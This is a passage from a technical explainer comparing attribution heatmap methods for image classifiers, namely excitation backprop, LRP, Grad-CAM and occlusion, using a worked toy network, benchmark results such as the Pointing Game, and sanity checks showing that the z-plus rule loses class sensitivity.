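In region 2 each pixel gets 2/11, so the MWP of the four pixels is (6, 1, 2, 2)/11. Steps 2 and 4 are ordinary forward and backward operations, which existing software provides. A ReLU passes the probability down unchanged, and a max-pooling neuron passes it to the position that held the maximum.

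### Why the walk usually stops before the pixels

In the example network, the walk can reach the pixels because their values are all positive. If a network subtracts the average colour from its input, some pixel values are negative, which breaks the first assumption. Zhang and colleagues therefore stop at an intermediate layer, sum the MWP over all channels at each position, and enlarge the resulting grid to the size of the image. In the example network, stopping at the feature maps gives 7/11 for region 1 and 4/11 for region 2.

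As in Grad-CAM, the chosen layer determines how fine the map is. Zhang and colleagues used held-out images to choose the fourth pooling layer for VGG-16 and the second for GoogleNet (Inception-V1). The exact choice mattered little in GoogleNet, where the contrastive version lost only a little accuracy even at a layer near the top with a grid 7 cells across.

### The same numbers as LRP

Multiplying the MWP by the class score of 8 gives (4.36, 0.73, 1.45, 1.45), which is the heatmap that LRP produced with the z-plus rule in both layers. This match holds in general because P(j | k) is the share of neuron k's relevance that the z-plus rule gives to neuron j. If every neuron in one layer has a relevance equal to the score times its MWP, the same is therefore true of the layer below. Samek and colleagues note that the formula is equivalent to LRP-α1β0 when activations are non-negative, and *Ground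 Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) states the equivalence for a network that uses this rule in every layer.

The methods still differ in two ways. The MWP sums to 1 whatever the score is, so, like a rescaled Grad-CAM map, it does not show how strong the evidence for the class is. Excitation backprop also ignores biases, whereas the version of the alpha-beta rule in *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) lets a positive bias absorb part of the relevance. For a neuron with pixel contributions of 6 and 1 and a bias of 1, that version passes down seven eighths of the relevance, while excitation backprop passes down all of the probability.

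### The contrastive version

Like other z-plus heatmaps, MWP maps for different classes can look alike. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, for which the "elephant" map also highlights the zebra.

Their remedy is to imagine a second output unit, the dual, whose weights are the negatives of the original ones. If the original unit detects elephants, the dual detects "non-elephant". Subtracting the dual's map cancels whatever supports both. Let P₀ be the starting distribution, P₁ the table of transition probabilities in the top layer, P̄₁ the same table for the dual, and P₂ to Pₙ₋₁ the tables for the layers below. The contrastive map (c-MWP) is then

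P₀P₁P₂…Pₙ₋₁ − P₀P̄₁P₂…Pₙ₋₁ = P₀(P₁ − P̄₁)P₂…Pₙ₋₁

Both units share the lower layers, so the method can subtract once at the top and pass the difference down in a single sweep. The last step sets negative values to zero.

For the example network, the signals just below the class score are:

| | A, region 1 | A, region 2 | B, region 1 | B, region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class unit | 7/11 | 4/11 | 0 | 0 |
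| Dual unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Difference | 7/11 | 4/11 | 0 | −1 |

In region 2, only the right pixel, which is the fourth pixel overall, has a positive weight to channel B, so it receives the whole −1. The result is (6, 1, 2, −9)/11, which, unlike the MWP, shows that the fourth pixel counts against the class. However, the final step changes this to (6, 1, 2, 0)/11, so a viewer cannot tell evidence against the class from no evidence.

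The contrastive map also exaggerates the counter-evidence. LRP with LRP-0 at the top and the z-plus rule below gave (6, 1, 2, −1), which differs only in the last number, because LRP kept channel B's actual contribution of −3. In the contrastive map, the dual unit has a total probability of 1, the same as the class unit, so the counter-evidence counts as much as all the evidence for the class. Channel B would get the same −1 if its weight in the score were a hundred times smaller. If the walk stops at the feature maps, region 2 gets 4/11 − 1 = −7/11 and appears blank, although on balance it raised the score.

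Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) note in *When Explanations Lie* that changing only the last layer's rule makes the maps more sensitive to the class but does not stop the z-plus rule in the layers below from converging towards a single pattern in deep networks.

### How much the normalisation matters

Zhang and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by checking whether the brightest point of a map fell on, or within 15 pixels of, an object of the requested category. They used GoogleNet and a difficult subset of the 2007 PASCAL VOC photographs, in which the requested objects cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present.

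| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full contrastive method | 72.3% |
| MWP, no contrast | 60.4% |
| Contrastive, normalised only at the end | 58.1% |
| Contrastive, no normalisation | 41.6% |
| Always pointing at the centre of the image | 42.6% |

The last two contrastive variants do not divide by the total positive input at each neuron. One of them computes the class map and the dual map separately and rescales each to sum to 1 before subtracting. This recovers some accuracy but is still less accurate than using no contrast.

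In the example network, without the division, each layer multiplies the signal by its activations again, so the non-contrastive map becomes (42, 7, 8, 8) and region 1's share rises from 64 to 75 per cent. Rescaling the whole map at the end cannot undo that change. More layers would compound the distortion.

Contrast helps only methods that treat positive and negative signals differently. Negating the output weights flips the sign of a gradient, so the two maps of absolute values are identical and their difference is zero. Deconvolution discards negative signals on the way down, and subtracting its two normalised maps raised its accuracy from 49.4 to 67.7 per cent. Much of the gain therefore comes from the contrast rather than from the random walk.

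### What the contrast leaves out

The contrastive map tends to shrink to the most distinctive part of an object. When Zhang and colleagues used the maps to draw boxes around the main objects in ImageNet photographs, the error was 57.0 per cent with c-MWP and 38.7 per cent with plain MWP. They also matched caption phrases to regions of the picture and counted how often a correct region was among the five highest-scoring. c-MWP did better than MWP on clothing (47.6 against 37.7 per cent) and body parts (24.5 against 16.1), but worse on people (63.5 against 68.6).

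These tests measure how well a map locates an object, which is not always what a user inspecting a classifier wants to know. In one photograph, the map highlighted a tap instead of the sink. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure and explain that the two often appear together, but the map may have described the classifier correctly, since a network can learn to recognise sinks by their taps. Zhang and colleagues interpret another map this way. It came from a classifier they trained on about six million stock photographs to predict some 18,000 user-supplied tags. The map for "father" fell mostly on the child, and they concluded that the classifier may rely strongly on the presence of a child to predict that tag.

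### Video and captions

*Excitation Backprop for RNNs* (Bargal, Zunino and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward. The paper's networks pass each video frame through VGG-16 and feed the results to an LSTM, which classifies the action or generates a caption. A heatmap for such a network should show both where and when the evidence appeared.

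The tanh functions in a standard LSTM violate both assumptions of excitation backprop. Bargal and colleagues used ReLUs instead and report similar performance, but this means that the method explains a redesigned LSTM rather than a standard one. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start at the output for an action or a word, at the time step of interest, and send the probability back through the LSTM's time steps to the top of VGG-16.
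2. Divide by the total over all neurons and all frames, so that frames compete with one another for a total of 1.
3. Repeat with the output weights negated, and subtract.
4. Continue down through VGG-16 separately for each frame, to a convolutional layer.

The sum of a frame's map indicates how strongly that frame supports the action. Bargal and colleagues find when the action happens by starting at the frame with the highest sum and extending in both directions until the sum turns negative. This requires keeping the negative values that the image version sets to zero.

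On about 3,000 videos with boxes around the people performing the actions, the brightest point fell on the person in 61.5 per cent of frames without the contrast and 39.1 per cent with it. The contrastive map highlighted the waves for surfing and the hoop for a basketball dunk. Many actions involve a person standing upright, so the person does little to distinguish one action from another. The non-contrastive version scored 55.8 per cent when run on single frames without the LSTM.

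The contrast was more useful for timing. Bargal and colleagues spliced actions into unrelated footage and tested how well each method located them. For actions of 65 frames whose length was known, the contrastive version had a mean average precision of 73.5 per cent and the plain version 56.3 per cent. The results on real, uncut videos were less impressive. The peak of the contrastive maps fell within the action in 65.1 per cent of cases, compared with 65.8 per cent for the peak of the network's predicted probability and 57.3 per cent for a random moment. Combining the two peaks gave 77.4 per cent, so the heatmaps contained some information that the probability lacked.

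### Work since 2025

Recent papers mostly study the z-plus rule itself or extend it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* shows how to compute the rule as a modified form of gradient times input. Each linear layer's output stays the same on the forward pass, but its gradient runs only through the positive contributions. The rule has no settings to tune and needs no stabilising constant.

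Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, group the z-plus rule with guided backpropagation because both filter out negative terms as they move down the network. In the example network, guided backpropagation gave (2, 1, 2, 1). Multiplying that by the pixel values gives (6, 1, 2, 2), which is the MWP before division by 11. The two results differ in deeper networks with mixed weights, but Zheng and colleagues argue that such maps generally show the input information a network uses rather than a score for each pixel.

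The assumption of non-negative responses can fail in newer architectures. Many use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that can produce slightly negative values, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If both terms of the sum are negative, the walk has no positive connection to follow. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) applied the z-plus rule to a network of this kind on 200 photographs and found that a median of 45 per cent of the output's relevance disappeared at these sums. Adding a fallback for this case restored conservation.

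*Playing the Network Backward* includes negative weights by turning the walk into a two-player game. Each negative weight on the path passes the turn to the other player, so a second one returns it to the first player. Pixels reached on the opponent's turn count against the class. In the example network, the third pixel therefore gets credit for lowering channel B, as it does under LRP-0. Excitation backprop doesn't give it this credit, even in its contrastive form. With the right settings, the game reproduces the whole alpha-beta family.

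The game also has a temperature that controls how strongly the walk favours the largest contributions. At a temperature of 0.5, the game squares the contributions before converting them to probabilities, so channel A's 7 and 4 would get 75 and 25 per cent instead of 64 and 36. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, *Playing the Network Backward* reports that a tuned version with a low temperature placed 71 per cent of its relevance inside the object's outline. The best existing method reached 64 per cent, and the untuned game, which is equivalent to the alpha-beta rule with α = 2, reached 51 per cent. But the tuned maps changed about four times as much as the untuned ones when the input changed slightly, and AttnLRP was better at identifying the pixels whose removal lowered the class score.

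## What each method uses, and how fine its output is

Activation maximisation, Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and excitation backprop use different information from a network, and their outputs range from a full synthetic image to a grid of 49 numbers. Two simpler techniques, occlusion and top-activating images, require no access to the weights.

| Method | Needs an actual input | Reads weights | Reads activations | Uses gradients | Keeps negative evidence | Form and resolution of output |
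|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | No | Yes, through the gradient | Only for the synthetic input | Yes, at every step | No, the search moves away from it | Synthetic image, as fine as the network's input |
| Top-activating images | Yes, a whole dataset | No | Only the unit's response | No | No | Whole photographs or patches |
| Plain gradient | Yes | Yes | Only which units are active | Yes | It has signs, but the usual heatmap drops them | One value per pixel |
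| Grad-CAM | Yes | Only above the chosen layer | Mainly the chosen layer's feature maps | Yes | It offsets positive evidence within a cell, then negative totals become zero | One value per cell |
| LRP | Yes | Yes, in every layer | Yes, in every layer | No | Yes with LRP-0 or epsilon, no with z-plus | One value per pixel |
| Excitation backprop | Yes | Mostly positive ones, down to the chosen layer | Yes, down to the chosen layer | No | MWP: no. c-MWP: subtracts it, then negative totals become zero | Usually one value per cell |
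| Occlusion | Yes | No | Only the output | No | Yes | One value per position of the covering square |

The plain gradient makes limited use of the image. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, point out that the gradient of a linear classifier is its weights, whatever the image. In a ReLU network, the image affects the gradient only by determining which units are active and which positions max pooling selects.

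The methods also require different levels of access to the network. Someone who can only submit images and see class scores can use occlusion or search for the images that most activate a class. The plain gradient requires derivatives too, and Grad-CAM, LRP and excitation backprop require access to the intermediate layers.

### Occlusion

Occlusion covers part of an image, runs the altered image through the network, and records how far the class score or probability falls. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's top label became "tennis ball". The strongest activation is not always the one that matters most for the class. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer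 responded to text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

In the example network, setting each pixel to zero in turn lowers the score by (8, 1, 3, −1), where −1 means the score rises by 1. Covering one region at a time lowers it by (7, 1). The separate drops for the first two pixels add up to 9, but covering both lowers the score by only 7, because setting the first pixel alone to zero switches on channel B.

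The result also depends on what replaces the removed pixels. If we replace each pixel with 1 instead of 0, the drops are (5, 0, 0, −1). The second and third pixels appear irrelevant because they already had the value 1. For real photographs, Fong and Vedaldi consider replacing pixels with a constant colour, random noise or a blurred copy of the image.

Fong and Vedaldi multiply an image by a mask of ones and take the derivative of the score with respect to the mask, which gives each pixel's value times its derivative. This product, gradient times input, is a linear estimate of how much the score falls when occlusion fades a pixel to black. In the example network, the estimate is (6, 1, 3, −2). It is exact for the two middle pixels but wrong for the other two, because channel B switches on or off as they fade.

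An occlusion map needs one forward pass for each position of the square that covers part of the image. Nishankar and colleagues measured an average of 11 seconds per image, compared with about 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM. The user also has to choose the size of the square. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and found that 35 pixels gave a good balance between sharp and smooth maps.

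Fong and Vedaldi avoid a fixed square by searching for the smallest region whose removal makes the network lose the class. Their mask m is 1 where the image stays and 0 where it becomes blurred, and they minimise

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f(m)

Here f(m) is the class probability for the masked image, and the first term penalises the amount removed. This version does use gradients, in a search of about 300 steps. Like activation maximisation, the search tends to find artefacts unless it is constrained. One mask put sharp patterns in the sky instead of removing the pole that the network had recognised. Fong and Vedaldi therefore use a coarse, smooth mask and shift it slightly at random during the search. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the resulting mask highlighted a spoon more than the jar of sauce. Covering each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, and the training photographs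 for that class seemed to show more spoons than jars.

### The same image with a second output

To see how each method treats negative evidence, suppose the example network has a second class score, sum(A) − 5 sum(B). For the image (3, 1, 1, 2), this score is 11 − 15 = −4.

| Method | First output, score 8 | Second output, score −4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | (2, 1, 2, 1) | (2, 1, 2, 1) |
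| MWP | (6, 1, 2, 2)/11 | (6, 1, 2, 2)/11 |
| c-MWP | (6, 1, 2, 0)/11 | (6, 1, 2, 0)/11 |
| Grad-CAM, by region | (7, 1) | (7, 0) |
| Gradient heatmap | (2, 1, 3, 1) | (2, 1, 7, 9) |
| LRP-0 | (6, 1, 3, −2) | (6, 1, 7, −18) |
| Occlusion, by pixel | (8, 1, 3, −1) | (16, 1, 7, −13) |
| Occlusion, by region | (7, 1) | (7, −11) |

The first three rows stay the same, each for a different reason. Channel B is inactive at the prototype, the MWP's random walk never follows negative weights, and c-MWP scales all evidence against the class so that it totals 1.

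Grad-CAM uses the actual weight. In region 2 it computes 4 − 5 × 3 = −11, which the final ReLU turns into 0. The resulting map, (7, 0), shows that region 2 no longer supports the class, but not that it counts strongly against the class or that the score is negative.

LRP-0 keeps the whole amount. Channel B in region 2 has a relevance of −15, of which 5 goes to the third pixel and −20 to the fourth. Each of these pixels also gets 2 through channel A, which brings their totals to 7 and −18. The four pixels add up to −4. If both layers use a different LRP rule, z-plus, the heatmap is the MWP multiplied by −4, so every pixel appears to count against the class, including those that support it.

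Top-activating images can also reveal the difference if the dataset contains two images whose order differs between the outputs. For example, the image (2, 0, 1, 0) does not activate channel B, so it scores 6 on both outputs. It ranks below our image on the first output and above it on the second.

### Where the resolution comes from

The grid of the chosen layer sets the resolution of Grad-CAM and the usual form of excitation backprop. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has 14 by 14 cells, which give 196 values. In many newer networks, that layer has 7 by 7 cells, which give 49 values spaced 32 pixels apart in a 224 by 224 image. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image produces smooth contours but adds no information, so the edge of a bright patch may not follow the edge of anything the network detected.

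A cell's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it, grows with each layer and overlaps heavily with those of neighbouring cells. Zhang and colleagues found that excitation backprop on VGG-16 captured larger areas with less spatial accuracy at higher layers, and located small features more precisely at lower layers.

A lower layer would therefore give a finer map, but its channels are less specific to the class. This affects Grad-CAM most because it gives each channel a single weight. A deep channel that responds to dog faces is active mainly on the dog, but a shallow channel that responds to vertical edges is active on both the dog and the fence behind it, and a single weight cannot separate the two. *There and Back Again* (2020) reports that Grad-CAM fails at every layer except the last convolutional one, and proposes combining maps from several layers to balance spatial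 detail against class information.

The plain gradient, by contrast, can fail at coarse layers. Zhang and colleagues computed gradient maps at three layers of GoogleNet, with grids 56, 14 and 7 cells across on the shorter side. The maps worked at the two finer layers but were meaningless at the coarsest. GoogleNet averages each feature map of that last layer, so the derivative is the same in every cell and carries no information about position. Grad-CAM gets its spatial information from the activations instead.

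Different methods usually use different layers, so a comparison between methods can reflect the layers instead. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) controlled for this by applying many methods at the same layers. The tests used grids of images from different classes and checked whether the map for one class highlighted the image from that class. All the backpropagation methods did poorly at the input layer. At the final layer, gradient times input located the right image about as well as Grad-CAM. So did integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the actual one. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage in such tests seems to come from the layer it uses rather than its formula.

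In an ordinary image grid, however, every image can influence the score, so heat on the wrong image is not necessarily a mistake. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a stricter setting, DiFull, which passes each image through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classification head. The score for one image then doesn't depend on the others, so any heat on them is an error.

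Pixel maps can also be made more class-specific without losing detail. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) addressed the z-plus rule's tendency to highlight every object. Its method keeps the usual rules in the lower layers but changes the starting relevance. A target class with probability p starts with p(1 − p), and each other class, with probability q, starts with −pq. If the target has probability 0.6 and the other two classes have 0.3 and 0.1, the starting values are 0.24, −0.18 and −0.06. The most probable non-target class gets the most negative value, which removes much of the relevance on other objects. In a photograph labelled "spider web", the method removed almost all the relevance on the spider. It did badly when the target object filled the picture or was only a minor part of it.

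### The Pointing Game

Most comparisons of these methods have tested how well a heatmap locates an object that people have marked, which is a different question from whether it reflects the network's decision. The Pointing Game, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2016, is the brightest-point test that they also used to compare versions of excitation backprop. On the 4,952 test photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007, the average accuracy over all categories for GoogleNet was:

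| Method | All images | Difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| c-MWP | 85.1% | 72.3% |
| Class activation mapping (CAM) | 80.8% | 61.9% |
| Plain gradient | 79.3% | 61.4% |
| MWP | 79.3% | 60.4% |
| Deconvolution | 74.3% | 49.4% |
| LRP | 72.8% | 50.2% |
| Centre of the image | 69.5% | 42.6% |

The difficult images are more informative, because pointing at the centre succeeds on most of the others. On the difficult images, c-MWP clearly scores highest, while CAM, the plain gradient and MWP score about the same. LRP does poorly, but the test predates the composite rules that practitioners now use.

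The test uses only the brightest point, which puts pixel maps at a disadvantage because one noisy pixel can decide the outcome, while each cell of a region map combines evidence from a wide patch. Zhang and colleagues therefore blurred the gradient, deconvolution and LRP maps, which helped slightly. They added the 15-pixel margin around objects to avoid penalising CAM for its coarse maps, which were only 7 cells across on the shorter side. For an object 30 pixels wide and high, that margin quadruples the target area.

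Fong and Vedaldi later ran the Pointing Game on about 20,000 photographs of crowded everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. Occlusion with a blurred circle reached 45.4 per cent, ahead of MWP (41.8) and Grad-CAM (41.1) but behind c-MWP (51.0). Occlusion doesn't use the network's weights, but it can locate objects about as well as most methods that do.

The original pointing game tests only for objects that are in the image, so Selvaraju and colleagues changed the rules to cover absent objects too. They made maps for the network's five most probable classes and let a method reject a class if the map's highest value fell below a threshold. Correctly rejecting an absent class counted as a hit. With a GoogleNet trained on COCO, Grad-CAM scored 70.58 per cent and c-MWP 60.30 per cent. The new rule probably suits Grad-CAM better, because Grad-CAM's values grow with the weights and activations behind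 the class score. The MWP always sums to 1, so its peak is a poor guide to whether the object is present.

Iwana and colleagues used another version, which counts every pixel above a threshold instead of only the brightest one. Guided Grad-CAM was more accurate than their softmax-gradient LRP when the threshold kept less than 67 per cent of the positive pixels, and less accurate when it kept more.

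### Drawing boxes

Zhang and colleagues ran their box test on about 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They kept the pixels above a multiple of the map's average, tuning the multiple separately for each method, and drew the tightest box around them. A box counted as correct if the area it shared with the annotated box was at least half of the area the two covered together. The error was 38.7 per cent for MWP, 41.6 for the plain gradient, 48.1 for CAM, 57.0 for c-MWP and 57.8 for LRP. c-MWP, which won the Pointing Game, came close to last here because a box must cover the whole object, not just its most distinctive part.

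Fong and Vedaldi repeated this test with three ways of choosing the threshold:

| Method | Fixed value | Share of total heat | Multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 44.0% | 43.1% | 43.2% |
| Plain gradient | 46.0% | 43.9% | 41.7% |
| MWP | 46.1% | 38.7% | 39.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1% | 48.0% | 47.5% |
| Occlusion | 51.2% | 49.4% | 48.6% |

The learned mask has the lowest error when the threshold is a fixed value, but it has a higher error than MWP and the plain gradient when the threshold is a multiple of the average. MWP improves by more than seven points when the threshold depends on the total heat, although its heatmaps are the same.

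Selvaraju and colleagues ran a harder version on VGG-16, in which the network also had to predict the class. Grad-CAM had an error of 56.5 per cent, CAM 57.2, the plain gradient 61.1 and c-MWP 70.9. These figures are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, who supplied the correct label. A further experiment suggests that including evidence that is not class-specific can also lower the error. Using the absolute value of each derivative in Grad-CAM reduced it from 59.7 to 58.2 per cent on a single crop of each image, even though the maps looked slightly worse. Selvaraju and colleagues note that most ImageNet photographs show only one class, so a map can do well without distinguishing between classes.

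### Benchmarks with exact outlines

Recent benchmarks use the object's outline instead of a box, which changes the scores considerably. Nishankar and colleagues ran the box-based pointing test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The boxes were so big that a random point landed inside one 61 per cent of the time, and on ResNet-50 eight of eleven methods scored at least 92 per cent. They also measured the share of a map's heat that fell within the object's exact outline. On the transformer Swin, Grad-CAM scored 100 per cent on the pointing test, but only 51 per cent of its heat fell within the outline, compared with 18 per cent for a random map. VarGrad, a pixel method that measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

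*Playing the Network Backward* compares several of the same methods on 565 photographs, again with exact outlines. For LRP, it uses the epsilon rule on VGG-16 and a composite with the gamma rule on ResNet-50, both chosen for localisation using separate images.

| Method | VGG-16: heat inside outline | VGG-16: brightest point inside | ResNet-50: heat inside outline | ResNet-50: brightest point inside |
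|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 61% | 83% | 71% | 84% |
| Grad-CAM | 56% | 83% | 66% | 87% |
| Plain gradient | 52% | 74% | 48% | 56% |

LRP scored lowest of the heatmap methods on the full image set in the 2016 Pointing Game, but it now places more of its heat on the object than Grad-CAM does. Grad-CAM still does better on ResNet-50 when only the brightest point counts.

The same paper shows how a scoring rule can favour coarse maps. KernelSHAP had the highest pointing score on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, at 96 per cent. It hides random combinations of image segments to estimate how much each segment contributes, and it gives every pixel in a segment the same value. Its brightest "point" is therefore a whole segment, which counted as a hit if any of its pixels lay on the object. When the test instead used a single pixel drawn at random from that segment, KernelSHAP scored lower than one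 of the paper's own methods, which had scored 86 per cent under the original rule.

How a benchmark treats signs also matters. Nishankar and colleagues took the absolute value of every heatmap before scoring it, so strong evidence against a class counted the same as strong evidence for it. The LRP-0 map for the example network's second output is (6, 1, 7, −18). Under that rule, its brightest point would be the fourth pixel, which counts most strongly against the class.

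A method's rank on one network is also a poor predictor of its rank on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing accuracy on each of their eight networks. The rank correlation between pairs of networks averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT, it was 0.17.

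## Whether heatmaps reflect the network's decision

A heatmap can highlight the right object without depending on anything the network has learned. For example, an edge detector, a simple filter that needs no training, outlines the dog in most photographs of dogs. Localisation scores therefore cannot measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. Annotators cannot mark the correct heatmap either, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, by altering the network or the image.

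### Replacing the learned weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a heatmap that explains its decisions should change when random numbers replace them. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Make a heatmap with the trained network.
2. Replace the output layer's weights with random ones and make the heatmap for the same image again.
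3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
4. At each stage, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

They used several measures of similarity. Spearman rank correlation measures how similarly two maps rank the pixels by importance. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, and identical maps score 1.

Suppose the output weights in the example network are randomised, changing from 1 to 0.3 for channel A and from −1 to −2 for channel B. The class score drops from 8 to −2.7, and the gradient changes from (2, 1, 3, −1) to (0.6, 0.3, 2.6, −3.7). Guided backpropagation gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.6, 0.3), which looks the same as the original (2, 1, 2, 1) once rescaled, and the MWP map from excitation backprop does not change. A positive random weight for channel B would have changed both maps, so in a network this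 small, whether the maps change depends on which random weights are drawn.

Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages. The gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed, while those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly did. Sixt and colleagues later confirmed that a bug in the code had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical even when early layers were randomised. In their own runs, the maps still stayed the same when the last layer was randomised.

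For some methods, whether they pass the randomisation test depends on how the maps are compared. Gradient times input includes the image itself, so the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised. The rank correlation with the original map also stayed high when computed on absolute values, but with signs included it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. By structural similarity (SSIM), Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did, so the conclusion that Grad-CAM passes does not rest on SSIM.

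A companion test shuffles the training labels instead of altering the weights. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, then compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the correct labels. Grad-CAM's maps were more fragmented with shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a handwritten digit, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

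### Why the z-plus rule loses the class

Sixt and colleagues found that excitation backprop and most forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also fail the randomisation test, and traced the failure to the z-plus rule. The shares this rule assigns in one layer form a matrix, where each column lists what one upper neuron passes to each lower neuron. No entry is negative because the rule counts only positive contributions. The full backward pass multiplies these matrices together.

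Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first upper neuron passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 0.3 to the second, and the second upper neuron passes on 0.4 and 0.6. After several such layers, one unit of relevance ends up as follows:

| Layers passed | Starting at the first neuron | Starting at the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.700, 0.300) | (0.400, 0.600) |
| 2 | (0.610, 0.390) | (0.520, 0.480) |
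| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 6 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.571, 0.429) |

Each extra layer takes weighted averages of the two previous results, which shrinks the gap between them by 70 per cent, so after six layers the starting point hardly affects the result.

Sixt and colleagues explain this geometrically, treating each column of the lowest layer's matrix as an arrow from the origin. The arrows have no negative coordinates, and together they span a cone. Adding a layer replaces them with positive mixtures of the old arrows, which must lie inside the cone. Under the conditions of their theorem, the cone keeps narrowing until only one direction is left.

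A matrix whose columns all point in one direction has rank 1 and can be written as C = cγᵀ. Multiplying it by any relevance vector v from the layers above gives

Cv = (γᵀv) c

The bracket is a single number, so the later layers can change the magnitude or sign of the heatmap but not its pattern c. Rescaling the heatmap for display hides its magnitude. Yet the network separates one class from another in its last layer.

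The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of matrices that converges to a limit with no zero column and no two orthogonal columns. Real networks have finitely many layers, so how far they converge has to be measured. Fully connected layers meet the conditions. Convolutions with 1 by 1 filters never mix positions, so their maps converge only within each cell, and the balance between regions can still depend on the class. Convolutions with overlapping filters mix positions, but more slowly than fully connected layers. On the 7 by 7 grid at the end of ResNet-50, a few such convolutions connect most of the image.

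The cone is no longer guaranteed to narrow when some shares are negative. Under LRP-0, for example, a neuron with contributions of 3 and −1 passes on 1.5 and −0.5 times its relevance, and the vector (1.5, −0.5) lies outside the positive region.

### Tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50

To see how far real networks converge, Sixt and colleagues used 200 ImageNet photographs and ran three tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

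They compared each photograph's heatmap for the correct class with its heatmap for a random class. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two heatmaps was very close to 1 for the converging methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. On VGG-16, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

They also repeated the randomisation test. The same methods produced similar maps even after some convolutional layers were randomised. Because randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a whole map, they also compared the original with the inverted map and kept the higher of the two similarities.

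In the third test, they kept the trained weights but replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random vectors. They passed these down and measured the cosine similarity of the results, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Five random vectors per image gave 1,000 paths. All the modified rules tested reached a similarity of at least 0.99, except LRP-0 (which they call LRP-z) and DeepLIFT, a method that passes down differences from a reference input. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 converged despite its negative terms. With α = 5 and β = 4 it converged less strongly on VGG-16, but such large values make the maps noisy. Even on a network with six layers, the median similarity for the z-plus rule was above 0.999999.

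DeepLIFT does not converge because its positive and negative signals affect each other as they pass from the output back to the input. When Sixt and colleagues separated the two signals, DeepLIFT converged as well.

Grad-CAM avoids this convergence because it uses the ordinary gradient, which has negative entries, and sends it back only as far as the last convolutional layer. The spatial pattern comes from that layer's feature maps, and the class determines how they are combined. Grad-CAM still has other faults. Sixt and colleagues cite earlier work in which a slight change to a network's architecture was enough to alter its Grad-CAM maps arbitrarily.

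Using different LRP rules in different layers helps in part. With LRP-0 in VGG-16's fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in its convolutional layers, randomising the weights changes the heatmap, but mainly in the brightness of whole regions. The detail within each region stays much the same, as it does in Guided Grad-CAM. This is compatible with Kohlbrenner and colleagues' finding that such a composite can separate a dog from a cat. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the composite does not prevent convergence across the image.

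Contrastive excitation backprop cancels the pattern that the class map and its opposite share, but the remaining difference can be small. If the two signals started at the two neurons in the example above, their difference after three layers would be (0.027, −0.027), which rescaling enlarges for display. The map therefore depends on the difference left after averaging, and Sixt and colleagues expect that adding more fully connected layers would make it insensitive to the class again.

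They suggest that few people noticed the problem because most test photographs show only one object. They also accept that the problem is tolerable in some uses, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local low-level features may be enough.

### The reply from the developers of LRP

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, defended the methods that fail the randomisation test. Several of these researchers, including Binder, had helped to develop LRP. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and, for each heatmap, replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches one after another with blurred copies. If the heatmap is faithful, the class probability should fall quickly. On their networks, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the randomisation test,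 guided backpropagation ranks below those three methods.

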